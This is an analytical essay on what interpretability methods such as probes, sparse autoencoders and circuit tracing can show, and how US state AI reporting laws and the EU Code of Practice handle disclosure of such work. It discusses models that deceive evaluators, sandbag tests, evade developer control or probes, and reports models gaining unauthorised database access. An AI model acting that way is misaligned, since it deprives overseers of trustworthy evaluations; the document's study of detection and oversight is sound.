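# Interpretability in AI reporting laws: what disclosure can and cannot show about model behaviour

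## Interpretability methods and the kinds of claim they support

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does by examining its internal computation. Governments have begun to pass reporting laws, which require AI developers to publish information about their models and safety practices or give it to a regulator. Some people want these reports to cover interpretability work as well. A regulator may then have to assess a claim such as "we examined the model's internals and found no sign of deception", which a developer could write after months of work or a single afternoon. The strength of that evidence depends on which method the developer used and how often it would fail to detect deception in a deceptive model.

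### What there is to examine

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. In the usual design, the transformer, each token has a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer uses these vectors to compute changes, which it adds to them. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model whose weights anyone can download, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers, so a ten-token question produces 340 vectors. These vectors have no labels showing what they represent. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, compares training to growing a plant, because the developer sets the conditions but cannot predict the structure that results.

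How much of this an investigator can examine depends on their access to the model. Black-box access gives only inputs and outputs. The chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, is also output, so black-box access is enough to read it. White-box access adds the weights, the activations or the gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model would alter its output. All the methods below need white-box access.

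One example will serve for all of them. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good model continues with "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together. The answer is the same either way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigated which of these happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, and *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise on Gemma.

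### Reading activations: probes and lenses

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property. To look for information about whether a city is in Texas, a researcher would run the model on several hundred sentences about cities, store the activation vector at each city's name, and label each vector "in Texas" or "not in Texas". The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and training adjusts the weights to separate the two groups. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences held back from training.

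A probe's high score can mislead, because a flexible classifier finds patterns in almost anything. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend training the same kind of probe on the same vectors with random labels, then subtracting its score from the original probe's. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones is poor evidence that the model encodes the property.

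A lens needs no labelled examples. It takes a vector from the middle of the network and applies the model's final step, which normally turns the last vector into a word. This gives a ranking of words for that point in the computation. The logit lens applies the final step unchanged, while the Jacobian lens first corrects for what the remaining layers do to a vector on average. Zahedi and colleagues typically found the state among the top five words at the city's name from layer 7 onwards with the Jacobian lens, but only from layer 22 with the logit lens.

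### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders produce a catalogue of what the activations contain without predefined labels. Researchers use them because single neurons usually respond to many unrelated concepts at once, so they learn little from examining neurons one by one.

The input is a very large collection of activations, recorded while the model reads ordinary text. Researchers train a second network to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum

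h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

in which every d is a direction from a large dictionary and nearly all of the amounts a are zero. The training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also penalises the use of many directions at once. Researchers call the directions features. The output is the dictionary, together with a list of the features active on any given prompt. A person, or another AI model, then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and gives it a name such as "Texas".

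A feature's name is an interpretation and can be imprecise. One of the Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found responds to text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with where Dallas is. The catalogue of features is also far from complete. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and believes even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

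### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps by which active features lead to an answer, which a list of those features does not show. Its input is a single prompt and the token the model produced in response. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in detail.

The researchers first build a replacement model, in which features replace the parts of the network that process each token separately. On a small test model, their best replacement predicted the same next token as the original for half of a varied set of prompts. For the prompt under study, they then add correction terms to the replacement so that its numbers match the original's exactly, and hold the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, fixed. With these patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the source feature's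 activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. Finally, they prune the connections that matter least. With the usual settings, this removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

The output is an attribution graph, a diagram of features and their effects on one another. Even after pruning, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and researchers sort the nodes by hand into readable groups. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital, and the two paths meet at "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use the two-step route and the direct one at the same time.

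All this describes the replacement model, which Ameisen and colleagues warn may reach the same output as the real model by different mechanisms. Their graphs also leave out why attention moved a piece of information from one token to another. A graph is therefore a hypothesis that someone has to test on the real model.

### Steering

Researchers can use steering to test an explanation of a model's behaviour. They change some activations while the model is running, let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the new answer with the one they would expect if the explanation were correct. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model named the capitals of other states. It answered "Sacramento" when they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features in their place.

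Zahedi and colleagues made the same exchange in Gemma with a formula short enough to give in full. If h is the vector at the word "Dallas", and t and c are the directions for Texas and California (each of length one), the edited vector is

h′ = h − (h·t)t + s|h·t|c

The product h·t measures how much "Texas" the vector holds. The formula removes that amount and adds s times as much "California". With s = 4 at layer 21, the model's answer changed from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). The same kind of swap produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of American cities, while random edits never did. The study covers one small model and only questions it already answered correctly, 25 of the 46 about American cities.

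### Three kinds of claim

Developers can use interpretability methods to support claims that a property is present, that an internal mechanism causes a behaviour, or that a property is absent. Each claim needs different evidence, so a report is hard to assess if it is unclear which one the developer is making.

"The model represents Texas when it reads Dallas" is a claim of presence. A probe is enough to support it if the probe does well on new examples and clearly beats its control. A lens reading is also enough if it does not appear for the wrong states. For some purposes, this is all that is needed. For example, an alarm triggered by activations typical of deceit can be useful even if nobody knows what role those activations play.

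But a model may carry information that it never uses. In Gemma, the Jacobian lens detects "Texas" both at the word "Dallas" and later at the last word of the prompt, just before the answer. Swapping in a different state at "Dallas" redirects the answer, but doing so at the last word gave the new state's capital in at most 8% of pairs. On the Dallas question, it made the model output "California" instead of its capital. A report based on the lens readings alone would have listed both places as steps in the model's reasoning.

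Readings can also point to the wrong mechanism. When Zahedi and colleagues asked for the capital of the country containing a foreign city, exchanging the country represented at the city's name changed the answer in 98% of pairs, which suggests that the answer depended on the country. But just before the answer, the capital was usually readable as early as the country was, which on its own would suggest a memorised pairing of city and capital.

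The claim that a model answers "Austin" because it represents Texas is causal, so supporting it requires intervention. Barez and colleagues set out three measures. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when researchers remove the component. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before the removal and 20 after it, the score is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. Sufficiency is the share that remains when researchers neutralise everything except the component. Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effect on others, since an edit that damages the whole model would also stop it from answering "Austin". Researchers also need to compare the removals with removals of random components of the same size.

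Even a good causal result supports only a narrow claim. Models often have several routes to the same answer, so a component may have contributed to a behaviour even if the behaviour survives its removal. A result on one prompt may also not hold on another. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", and they got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

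A claim of absence, such as "The model does not represent Texas here", can easily be wrong. In Gemma, a researcher using only the logit lens at layer 21 would typically have found no state at the city's name. Yet exchanging the state at that layer changed the answer in 92% of pairs, so the model was using information that a standard tool missed.

A better tool can still miss information, but in different places. The Jacobian lens reads place names well. But when Gemma had to give a word's opposite or its French translation, the lens ranked the word only about 200th at the word's own position in an early layer. Edits based on the lens worked at most 7% of the time. Copying over the whole vector from a prompt with a different word changed the answer in 80 to 88% of cases, so the vector did contain the information. Testing the lens on countries and cities would not have revealed this failure.

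Texas is easier to find in a model's activations than deception, because it has a name and should appear whenever the prompt mentions Dallas. Nobody knows in advance what form deception would take, which layers it would appear in, or which inputs would bring it out, and a model may represent it through concepts that people have no word for. To support a claim of absence, a developer would have to show that the search covered the plausible forms, layers and inputs. It would also have to show that the method reliably finds such things when they exist, by testing it on models with known faults and measuring its miss rate, the share of real faults it fails to detect. Without the miss rate, readers cannot tell whether a clean finding, a report that a search found nothing, reflects a real absence or a weak search.

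Barez and colleagues consider it improper to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a property is missing, or to judge a model's safety from probe results. Yet they also list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need such methods, because behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, likewise doubt that anyone can credibly claim a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. Internal evidence may be indispensable for a claim that a capability is absent, but current methods may still be too incomplete to supply it. Until they improve, a developer can better support a narrower claim, for instance that a named probe, applied at stated layers to a stated set of prompts, did not exceed its threshold.

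### Three kinds of legal duty

A law can require developers to disclose what they did, to perform a test, or to give outsiders access. These are quite different requirements, but people tend to conflate them in public debate.

A duty to disclose requires a developer to describe its interpretability work, and a developer that did none can comply by saying so. The regulator can check whether the developer has named the method, layers, prompts and controls it used, but cannot repeat the work.

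A duty to perform a test goes further, since the law or the regulator must specify the test and what counts as passing. Amodei opposes this for the time being because it is not clear what such a law should require, and he favours disclosure. He runs a company that the law would bind, so his preference deserves some caution. But the survey by Barez and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, supports him on the technical point. Researchers use incompatible measures and often report the examples on which their method did well, so passing a test written into law today could mean very little.

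A duty to give access lets people outside the company run their own experiments. Orgad and colleagues point out that most methods need the weights and activations, which the makers of the most powerful models usually withhold. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library that draws attribution graphs for popular models with downloadable weights, but outsiders still cannot apply it to a closed model. A developer can give access without handing over a copy of the weights by letting examiners run experiments on its own servers. To check a causal claim, the examiners must be able to change activations as well as read them. With read-only access to Gemma, they would have seen "Texas" in two places but could not have found out which one the model used.

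## The proposal to disclose interpretability work, and the American state laws

When Dario Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025, no American state had a reporting law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one since, with Anthropic's support. All three laws follow the general approach Amodei recommended, requiring developers to disclose their safety work but letting them choose the tests. The disclosure rules leave out his more specific suggestion that the disclosures cover interpretability.

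### The case for disclosure in 2025

Amodei's long-term aim is a test that he compares to an MRI scan. A developer would use it to examine a model's internals before release, with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round the model's safety training. The developer would then retrain the model and scan it again to check whether the retraining had worked. Amodei thinks behavioural tests are unreliable for this purpose because a deceptive model may also deceive its testers.

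In April 2025 Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on such a test existing within five to ten years. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but work from 2026 does not suggest that the field is about to reach it. Barez and colleagues still considered it improper to judge a model's safety from probe results, and the rules Amodei proposed in June 2026 do not include an interpretability test.

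Amodei thought governments could not sensibly require the scan, since it did not exist. He wanted governments to make developers disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other's methods, and outsiders could see which companies were behaving more responsibly. He hoped this would start a "race to the top".

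Both benefits depend on how much detail the disclosures contain. A competitor can learn from a report that names a method and describes the experiment, but not from one that only mentions "interpretability techniques". Outsiders can tell a responsible developer from a careless one only if the careless one could not honestly write the same report.

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives a further reason for Anthropic's position at the time. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks from AI but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the worst dangers. If developers had to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and to report serious incidents, legislators could later use this evidence to write narrower and better rules.

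### How California dropped its audits

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to regulate the most powerful models. He then convened a group of experts to propose a policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Anthropic had suggested transparency about developers' safety policies to the group as a possible direction for state law.

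Wiener's next bill, SB 53, lost much of its verification before it became law. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, one draft required annual outside audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require them. A later analysis from the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed developers' assessments of the models they use internally from public disclosure.

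Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had endorsed the bill earlier that September. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company approved of how the law put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, without prescriptive technical requirements. But disclosure leads to verification only if someone checks what the developers disclose.

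### What the three laws require

New York's legislature rewrote its law, the RAISE Act, in early 2026, and the governor signed the new version on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Both laws take most of their wording from California's law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate their models in these states as well as everywhere else.

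The definitions are nearly identical in SB 53 (as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA), the New York State Senate's version of the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

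These laws concern only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A developer that used interpretability to study why its model flatters users would not normally have to report that work.

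Large developers publish two kinds of document. The first is a framework describing how the company manages catastrophic risk. It covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of the weights, and the risk that a model used internally will evade the company's oversight. The developer must also follow the framework.

The other document is a transparency report, due whenever the company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It summarises the company's risk assessments under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The company may put this information in its system card, the document developers already publish about a model's testing. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A company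 with revenue of $400 million could therefore release a frontier model without publishing any risk assessment.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework due | From 2026 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
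| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |

The Illinois act sets no separate start date for its rule on transparency reports, so the rule presumably applies from January 2027, when the act takes effect. Large developers would then spend a year summarising assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though they can probably use the framework they already publish in California.

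Illinois differs from the other two states mainly in requiring a yearly audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules and explains any material deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

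None of the three laws mentions interpretability in its rules on frameworks, transparency reports, incidents or audits. The only model internals those rules mention are the weights, which developers must protect from theft and tampering. Interpretability might help to assess some of the risks the laws cover, especially the risk that a model deceives its developer or evades control, but the developer decides whether to use it.

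An Illinois audit would help only a little with this. If a developer committed to an interpretability test in its framework, the auditor could check that the developer had carried it out, but would not have to judge whether the test could find anything.

### What a developer could write under SB 53

Suppose a large developer trains a probe to detect deception in a new model. It runs the probe at two layers on a few hundred prompts, and the probe's score never reaches the alarm threshold. Under SB 53, how much the developer must publish about this test depends mainly on what it has already written in its framework.

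If the framework does not mention the probe, the developer can treat the work as research and leave it out of the transparency report. If the framework makes the probe part of its risk assessment, the report has to summarise the assessment and its result. But SB 53 does not set a minimum amount of detail for the summary, so "An analysis of the model's internals found no evidence of deception" might well be enough. The developer would not have to disclose the layers, the prompts, the threshold, or how often the probe misses deception in models known to deceive.

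Under the framework, a precise promise can also be legally risky. A developer that promises to run a particular probe before every release breaks the law if it skips the probe even once, and risks a penalty of up to $1 million. If it had only promised to "draw on interpretability where appropriate", it could skip the probe with little legal risk.

Amodei's 2025 essay contains a sentence of this looser kind. He wrote that interpretability tests would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at a high level of its safety policy. The essay is not a framework, and SB 53 was still a bill when he wrote it. But if the sentence appeared in a framework, an attorney general would have little to enforce, because it is a prediction that doesn't commit the company to anything.

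A developer can also change the promises in its framework. If the change is a "material modification", the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not define that term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so a company that replaced a specific test with a general reference to interpretability could argue that the change was not material.

The main safeguard is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would cover a developer that claimed to have run a probe it never ran. It would probably also cover one that ran five probes, got alarms from four and reported only the fifth. An honest report of a weak search is harder to challenge, because the ban exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. Nothing in the text requires a developer to test its method on known cases, but a court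 might decide that a claim about deception is reasonable only if the developer has done so.

Developers may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could have a sound reason to withhold the exact design of a deception probe, since someone who knew it could train a model to evade it. In Illinois the auditor will be able to read the redacted details. California's SB 53 does not require an auditor, so the public there would have to accept the developer's reason.

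### Whether a legal test would freeze the technique

The history of the field supports Amodei's caution about mandates. By his account, interpretability researchers worked on image models until about 2020 and found single neurons that responded to things such as cars and wheels. When some of them turned to language models, single neurons proved much less useful, so they adopted sparse autoencoders. By 2025 they had moved on to circuits. A law that prescribed the best method at any of these points would soon have been out of date.

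An outdated test would waste money, and it would do further harm because developers could cite a pass as evidence of safety. In the Gemma experiments, for example, the logit lens typically missed a state that the model was using at one layer. If the law had required that lens, a developer could have reported a clean result and fully complied.

But this objection is to naming a method in law. Legislators could instead set a standard of evidence, requiring any developer that makes a claim about its model's internals to state the method, layers and prompts it used, and to report the method's miss rate on models with known faults. The developer could then replace sparse autoencoders with something better without waiting for a new law. Illinois already takes a similar approach to audits, which must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" that the act does not specify.

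A developer could avoid such a rule by making no claims about internals. A legislature could address this by requiring developers to state whether they did any interpretability work on the model, even if they did none. That would take very little effort and would provide something to measure in Amodei's race to the top, but it would not establish how much interpretability work is enough.

The states also differ in how easily they could add requirements later. California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates only to SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act will recommend changes to any part of it in annual reports from 2028. The act also provides for rulemaking, which may let the state specify what describing safety practices "in detail" involves.

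### Whether disclosure rewards vagueness

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers were not publishing enough. The law makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardise it, so two developers can both comply while describing the same test at very different lengths. Illinois goes slightly further by requiring summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier to collect but does not make their contents comparable.

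The incentives seem to favour developers that write vaguely, because vague promises are harder to break and vague reports give critics less to examine. A developer that studies its model's internals may also have to report incidents that others would not. Critical safety incidents include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a company that never looks for such deception is less likely to find it and have to report it.

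Commercial interests could encourage or discourage disclosure. A company with a good method may want to publish it to attract customers and researchers. But Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a "unique advantage" by selling interpretability, particularly in industries that value explanations of decisions. He meant this to encourage competitors to invest in interpretability. The prospect of such an advantage also gives a developer a reason to treat its best methods as trade secrets, which the state laws allow it to redact.

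Amodei was therefore right that legislators in 2025 could not have written a good interpretability test. His case for disclosure is weaker when the law lets developers decide what to disclose. If a careful company and a careless one can both comply by publishing the same vague sentence, competitors learn nothing from it and the public cannot tell the companies apart.

### Amodei's move to mandatory testing

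By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he argues that the risks that were uncertain in 2023 and 2024 have become clear. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he considers proof of serious risks to cybersecurity, including possible disruption of banks and critical infrastructure. He thinks biological risks may soon follow, and serious risks from AI systems acting on their own may come soon after that.

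He now wants governments to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain level of computing power. This could be a public agency or private organisations authorised by the government. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block or deter the model's release.

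This is a duty to perform tests, and in 2025 Amodei opposed such a duty for interpretability. He says he changed his position because AI has become more dangerous. He does not claim that interpretability has become reliable enough to require, so his earlier objection to a mandatory scan could still stand. The new proposal avoids that objection by specifying which risks must be assessed and leaving the methods to standards and the testers.

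Interpretability would matter most in the loss-of-control tests, because a model might behave well only while someone is testing it. A tester would need white-box access to look for this in the model's internals, and the elements that Amodei lists do not include such access. Without it, the tester would have to rely on the behavioural evidence that he called unreliable in 2025.

Amodei's change of position also makes it harder to dismiss his views as self-interest. In 2025 he argued against a duty that would have burdened his own company, and in 2026 he argued for one. Anthropic might still benefit if smaller rivals found mandatory testing harder to afford, although the computing threshold would exempt many of them.

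### SB 53's first year

Early judgements of SB 53 rested on little evidence. The law requires large developers to follow their frameworks and publish the results of their assessments, though nobody outside the company has to verify either. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) was therefore too harsh when it concluded in January 2026 that the law provides only a "disclosure of intent". In February Wiener thought it was too soon to judge the law and predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

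The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a fuller review in November 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) observe that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They accept part of the argument about freezing techniques, warning that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. But they also warn that waiting can leave society exposed to serious harm, and they value SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws.

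The review's most relevant point for interpretability is that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. Singer and colleagues also think the state must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of them have a stake in the outcome. One has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under SB 53.

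California has begun to build the auditing industry it was waiting for when it dropped the audit requirement. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AI auditors will have to register with the state and meet rules on independence, and some can apply for a higher, government-recognised status. The original deadline for registration was January 2029, but an executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Developers still don't have to hire an auditor, although an audit may reduce their legal liability.

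The audits these laws cover examine whether a developer has the internal controls, processes and systems it needs to comply with state law. Like the Illinois audits, they could show that a company ran the probe described in its framework, but they need not test whether the probe works. The executive order also raises the possibility of placing government-recognised auditors inside frontier companies. Their value for interpretability would depend on whether they could run their own experiments on the models or only read records of the company's experiments.

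## The European Union's Code of Practice

In the European Union, most developers of the most capable models have agreed to send the regulator a detailed, confidential report on each model, and the regulator can demand to run its own experiments on the models. The American state laws, by contrast, rely mainly on what developers publish. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Code of Practice that accompanies it explicitly requires developers to run interpretability tests. But both call for "state of the art" evaluations, which could make such tests compulsory in practice if the methods become good enough.

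### From Article 55 to the Model Report

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Articles 13 and 86 cover explanations of high-risk systems and their decisions. Article 55 sets separate rules for frontier models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

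Article 55 is short, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments on safety and security, each divided into numbered measures. Every signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control includes the risk that a model deceives people or seeks power.

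Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does. Signing gives a company more legal certainty, but Samwald and colleagues note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

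The main disclosure the Code requires from a signatory is the Safety and Security Model Report. The signatory must send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time the model reaches the EU market, and may redact only what national security law requires. In the report, the signatory must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. Signatories normally have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

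The public may see much less. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

Because of this confidentiality, a developer can give the AI Office the exact design of a deception probe, which it might redact from a public report. But competitors and the public never see that design, so the Code does more than the state laws to inform a regulator and less to start the "race to the top" that Amodei wanted.

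### What the Code requires on model internals

Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". Its examples include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, attempts to make the model misbehave, simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but not interpretability. The closest example is "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, which could be used to measure how often a method misses the fault. Since these are only examples, a developer can include interpretability or leave it out.

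Appendix 3.2 comes closer to requiring interpretability. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The suggested techniques include more computing time, better tools, different prompts and further training. None of them involves reading the model's activations, although a reliable probe for sandbagging would serve the same purpose.

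Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluation teams have adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, gradients, chains of thought and logits (the raw scores from which a model chooses its next token). Independent external evaluators get access on the same terms. However, the developer makes the first judgement about what is appropriate, and must weigh the risk that wider access poses to the model's security. The appendix does not specify whether evaluators may change activations, which they would need to do to check a causal claim.

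Under the Code, developers should also consider monitoring chains of thought that users cannot see, and filtering out training data that could make the model's written reasoning unfaithful. Measure 7.5 requires the Model Report to cover material changes in the risk landscape, such as a chain of thought that is less legible to people. If a new model began to reason in shorthand that people struggled to read, its developer would probably have to tell the AI Office.

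The glossary comes closest to treating interpretability as part of good testing. Evaluations must have "internal validity", meaning that their results are as accurate as science allows and free from serious methodological flaws. One suggested way to show this is with reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" and that evaluators can read. But a chain of thought does not always reflect the process that produced the answer, so a developer would need a way to check that the traces are representative.

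Finally, Appendix 1.3.3 lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of systemic risk. Developers must consider such sources when they look for risks beyond the four they always have to assess, but the entry does not require them to fix the problem. Nobody can yet fully explain how any frontier model works, so the entry does little to distinguish one model from another.

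### What a developer would report about a deception probe

The developer in the SB 53 example ran a deception probe that flagged nothing. In California, what it must publish about the test depends mainly on its own framework. Under the Code, disclosure depends on whether the result is relevant to understanding a systemic risk. Measure 7.3 requires "all results" of relevant evaluations, with descriptions of how the developer conducted and scored them.

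If the developer relied on the probe to conclude that the risk of deception was acceptable, it would have to report the result and explain the method. A proper description would include the layers, prompts and threshold. A developer that treated the probe as research could argue that it was not an evaluation. That argument would be hard to defend if the probe had raised an alarm. Samwald and colleagues define evaluation broadly, as a technique for assessing systemic risk, and the alarm would clearly be relevant.

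The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These would reveal little about a probe. If 5% of the model's responses contained deception that the probe had missed, five random samples would include none of those responses about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 60 the chance of seeing none falls to about 5%. Even then, someone would have to recognise the deception by reading the text. The samples need not include the activations, so the AI Office could not use them to rerun the probe.

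Another way the Code suggests to show internal validity is to measure statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real effect. For a deception probe, the natural equivalent is the share of deceptive models or responses it catches. The Code does not explicitly call for a miss rate, but this share gives it, since a probe that catches 70% misses 30%. The AI Office could reasonably object to a finding of no deception from a probe that the developer had never tried on a model known to deceive. The developer could reply that power is only an example, but would still have to show in some other way that the result was accurate.

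### When "state of the art" could require interpretability

Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks. Developers could therefore keep a method out of best practice by declining to use it, but not out of the state of the art.

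The AI Office would struggle to insist on a general interpretability scan today. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing are at the forefront of research, which on a very broad reading of the Code would already make interpretability compulsory. But evaluations must also suit the risk and produce accurate, reproducible results that hold outside the test, and a new method that often fails does not meet this standard.

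A narrower test could become compulsory much sooner. Suppose researchers build 100 models that hide a dangerous capability during testing. The best behavioural evaluation detects 60, while a probe detects 90 and rarely raises a false alarm. Other teams then reproduce the result on several kinds of frontier model. A signatory that used only the behavioural evaluation would find it hard to claim that it had used state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of sandbagging.

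A developer that skipped the probe would have two possible defences. First, the Code lets developers use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk. This might work for a weak model that plainly cannot build a weapon, but it is unlikely to work for deception, which a model may hide during behavioural tests. Second, the Code encourages alternatives that produce equal or better safety outcomes, so the developer could skip the probe if, for example, monitoring the chain of thought exposed just as many of the 100 models.

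The developer makes the initial choice of a state-of-the-art method. Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of its reasons and give them to the AI Office on request. The developer may also have to reconsider its choice after release. One of the Code's examples of a reason to update a Model Report is a material improvement in evaluation methods, if the improvement seriously undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. A breakthrough in interpretability could therefore affect models already in use.

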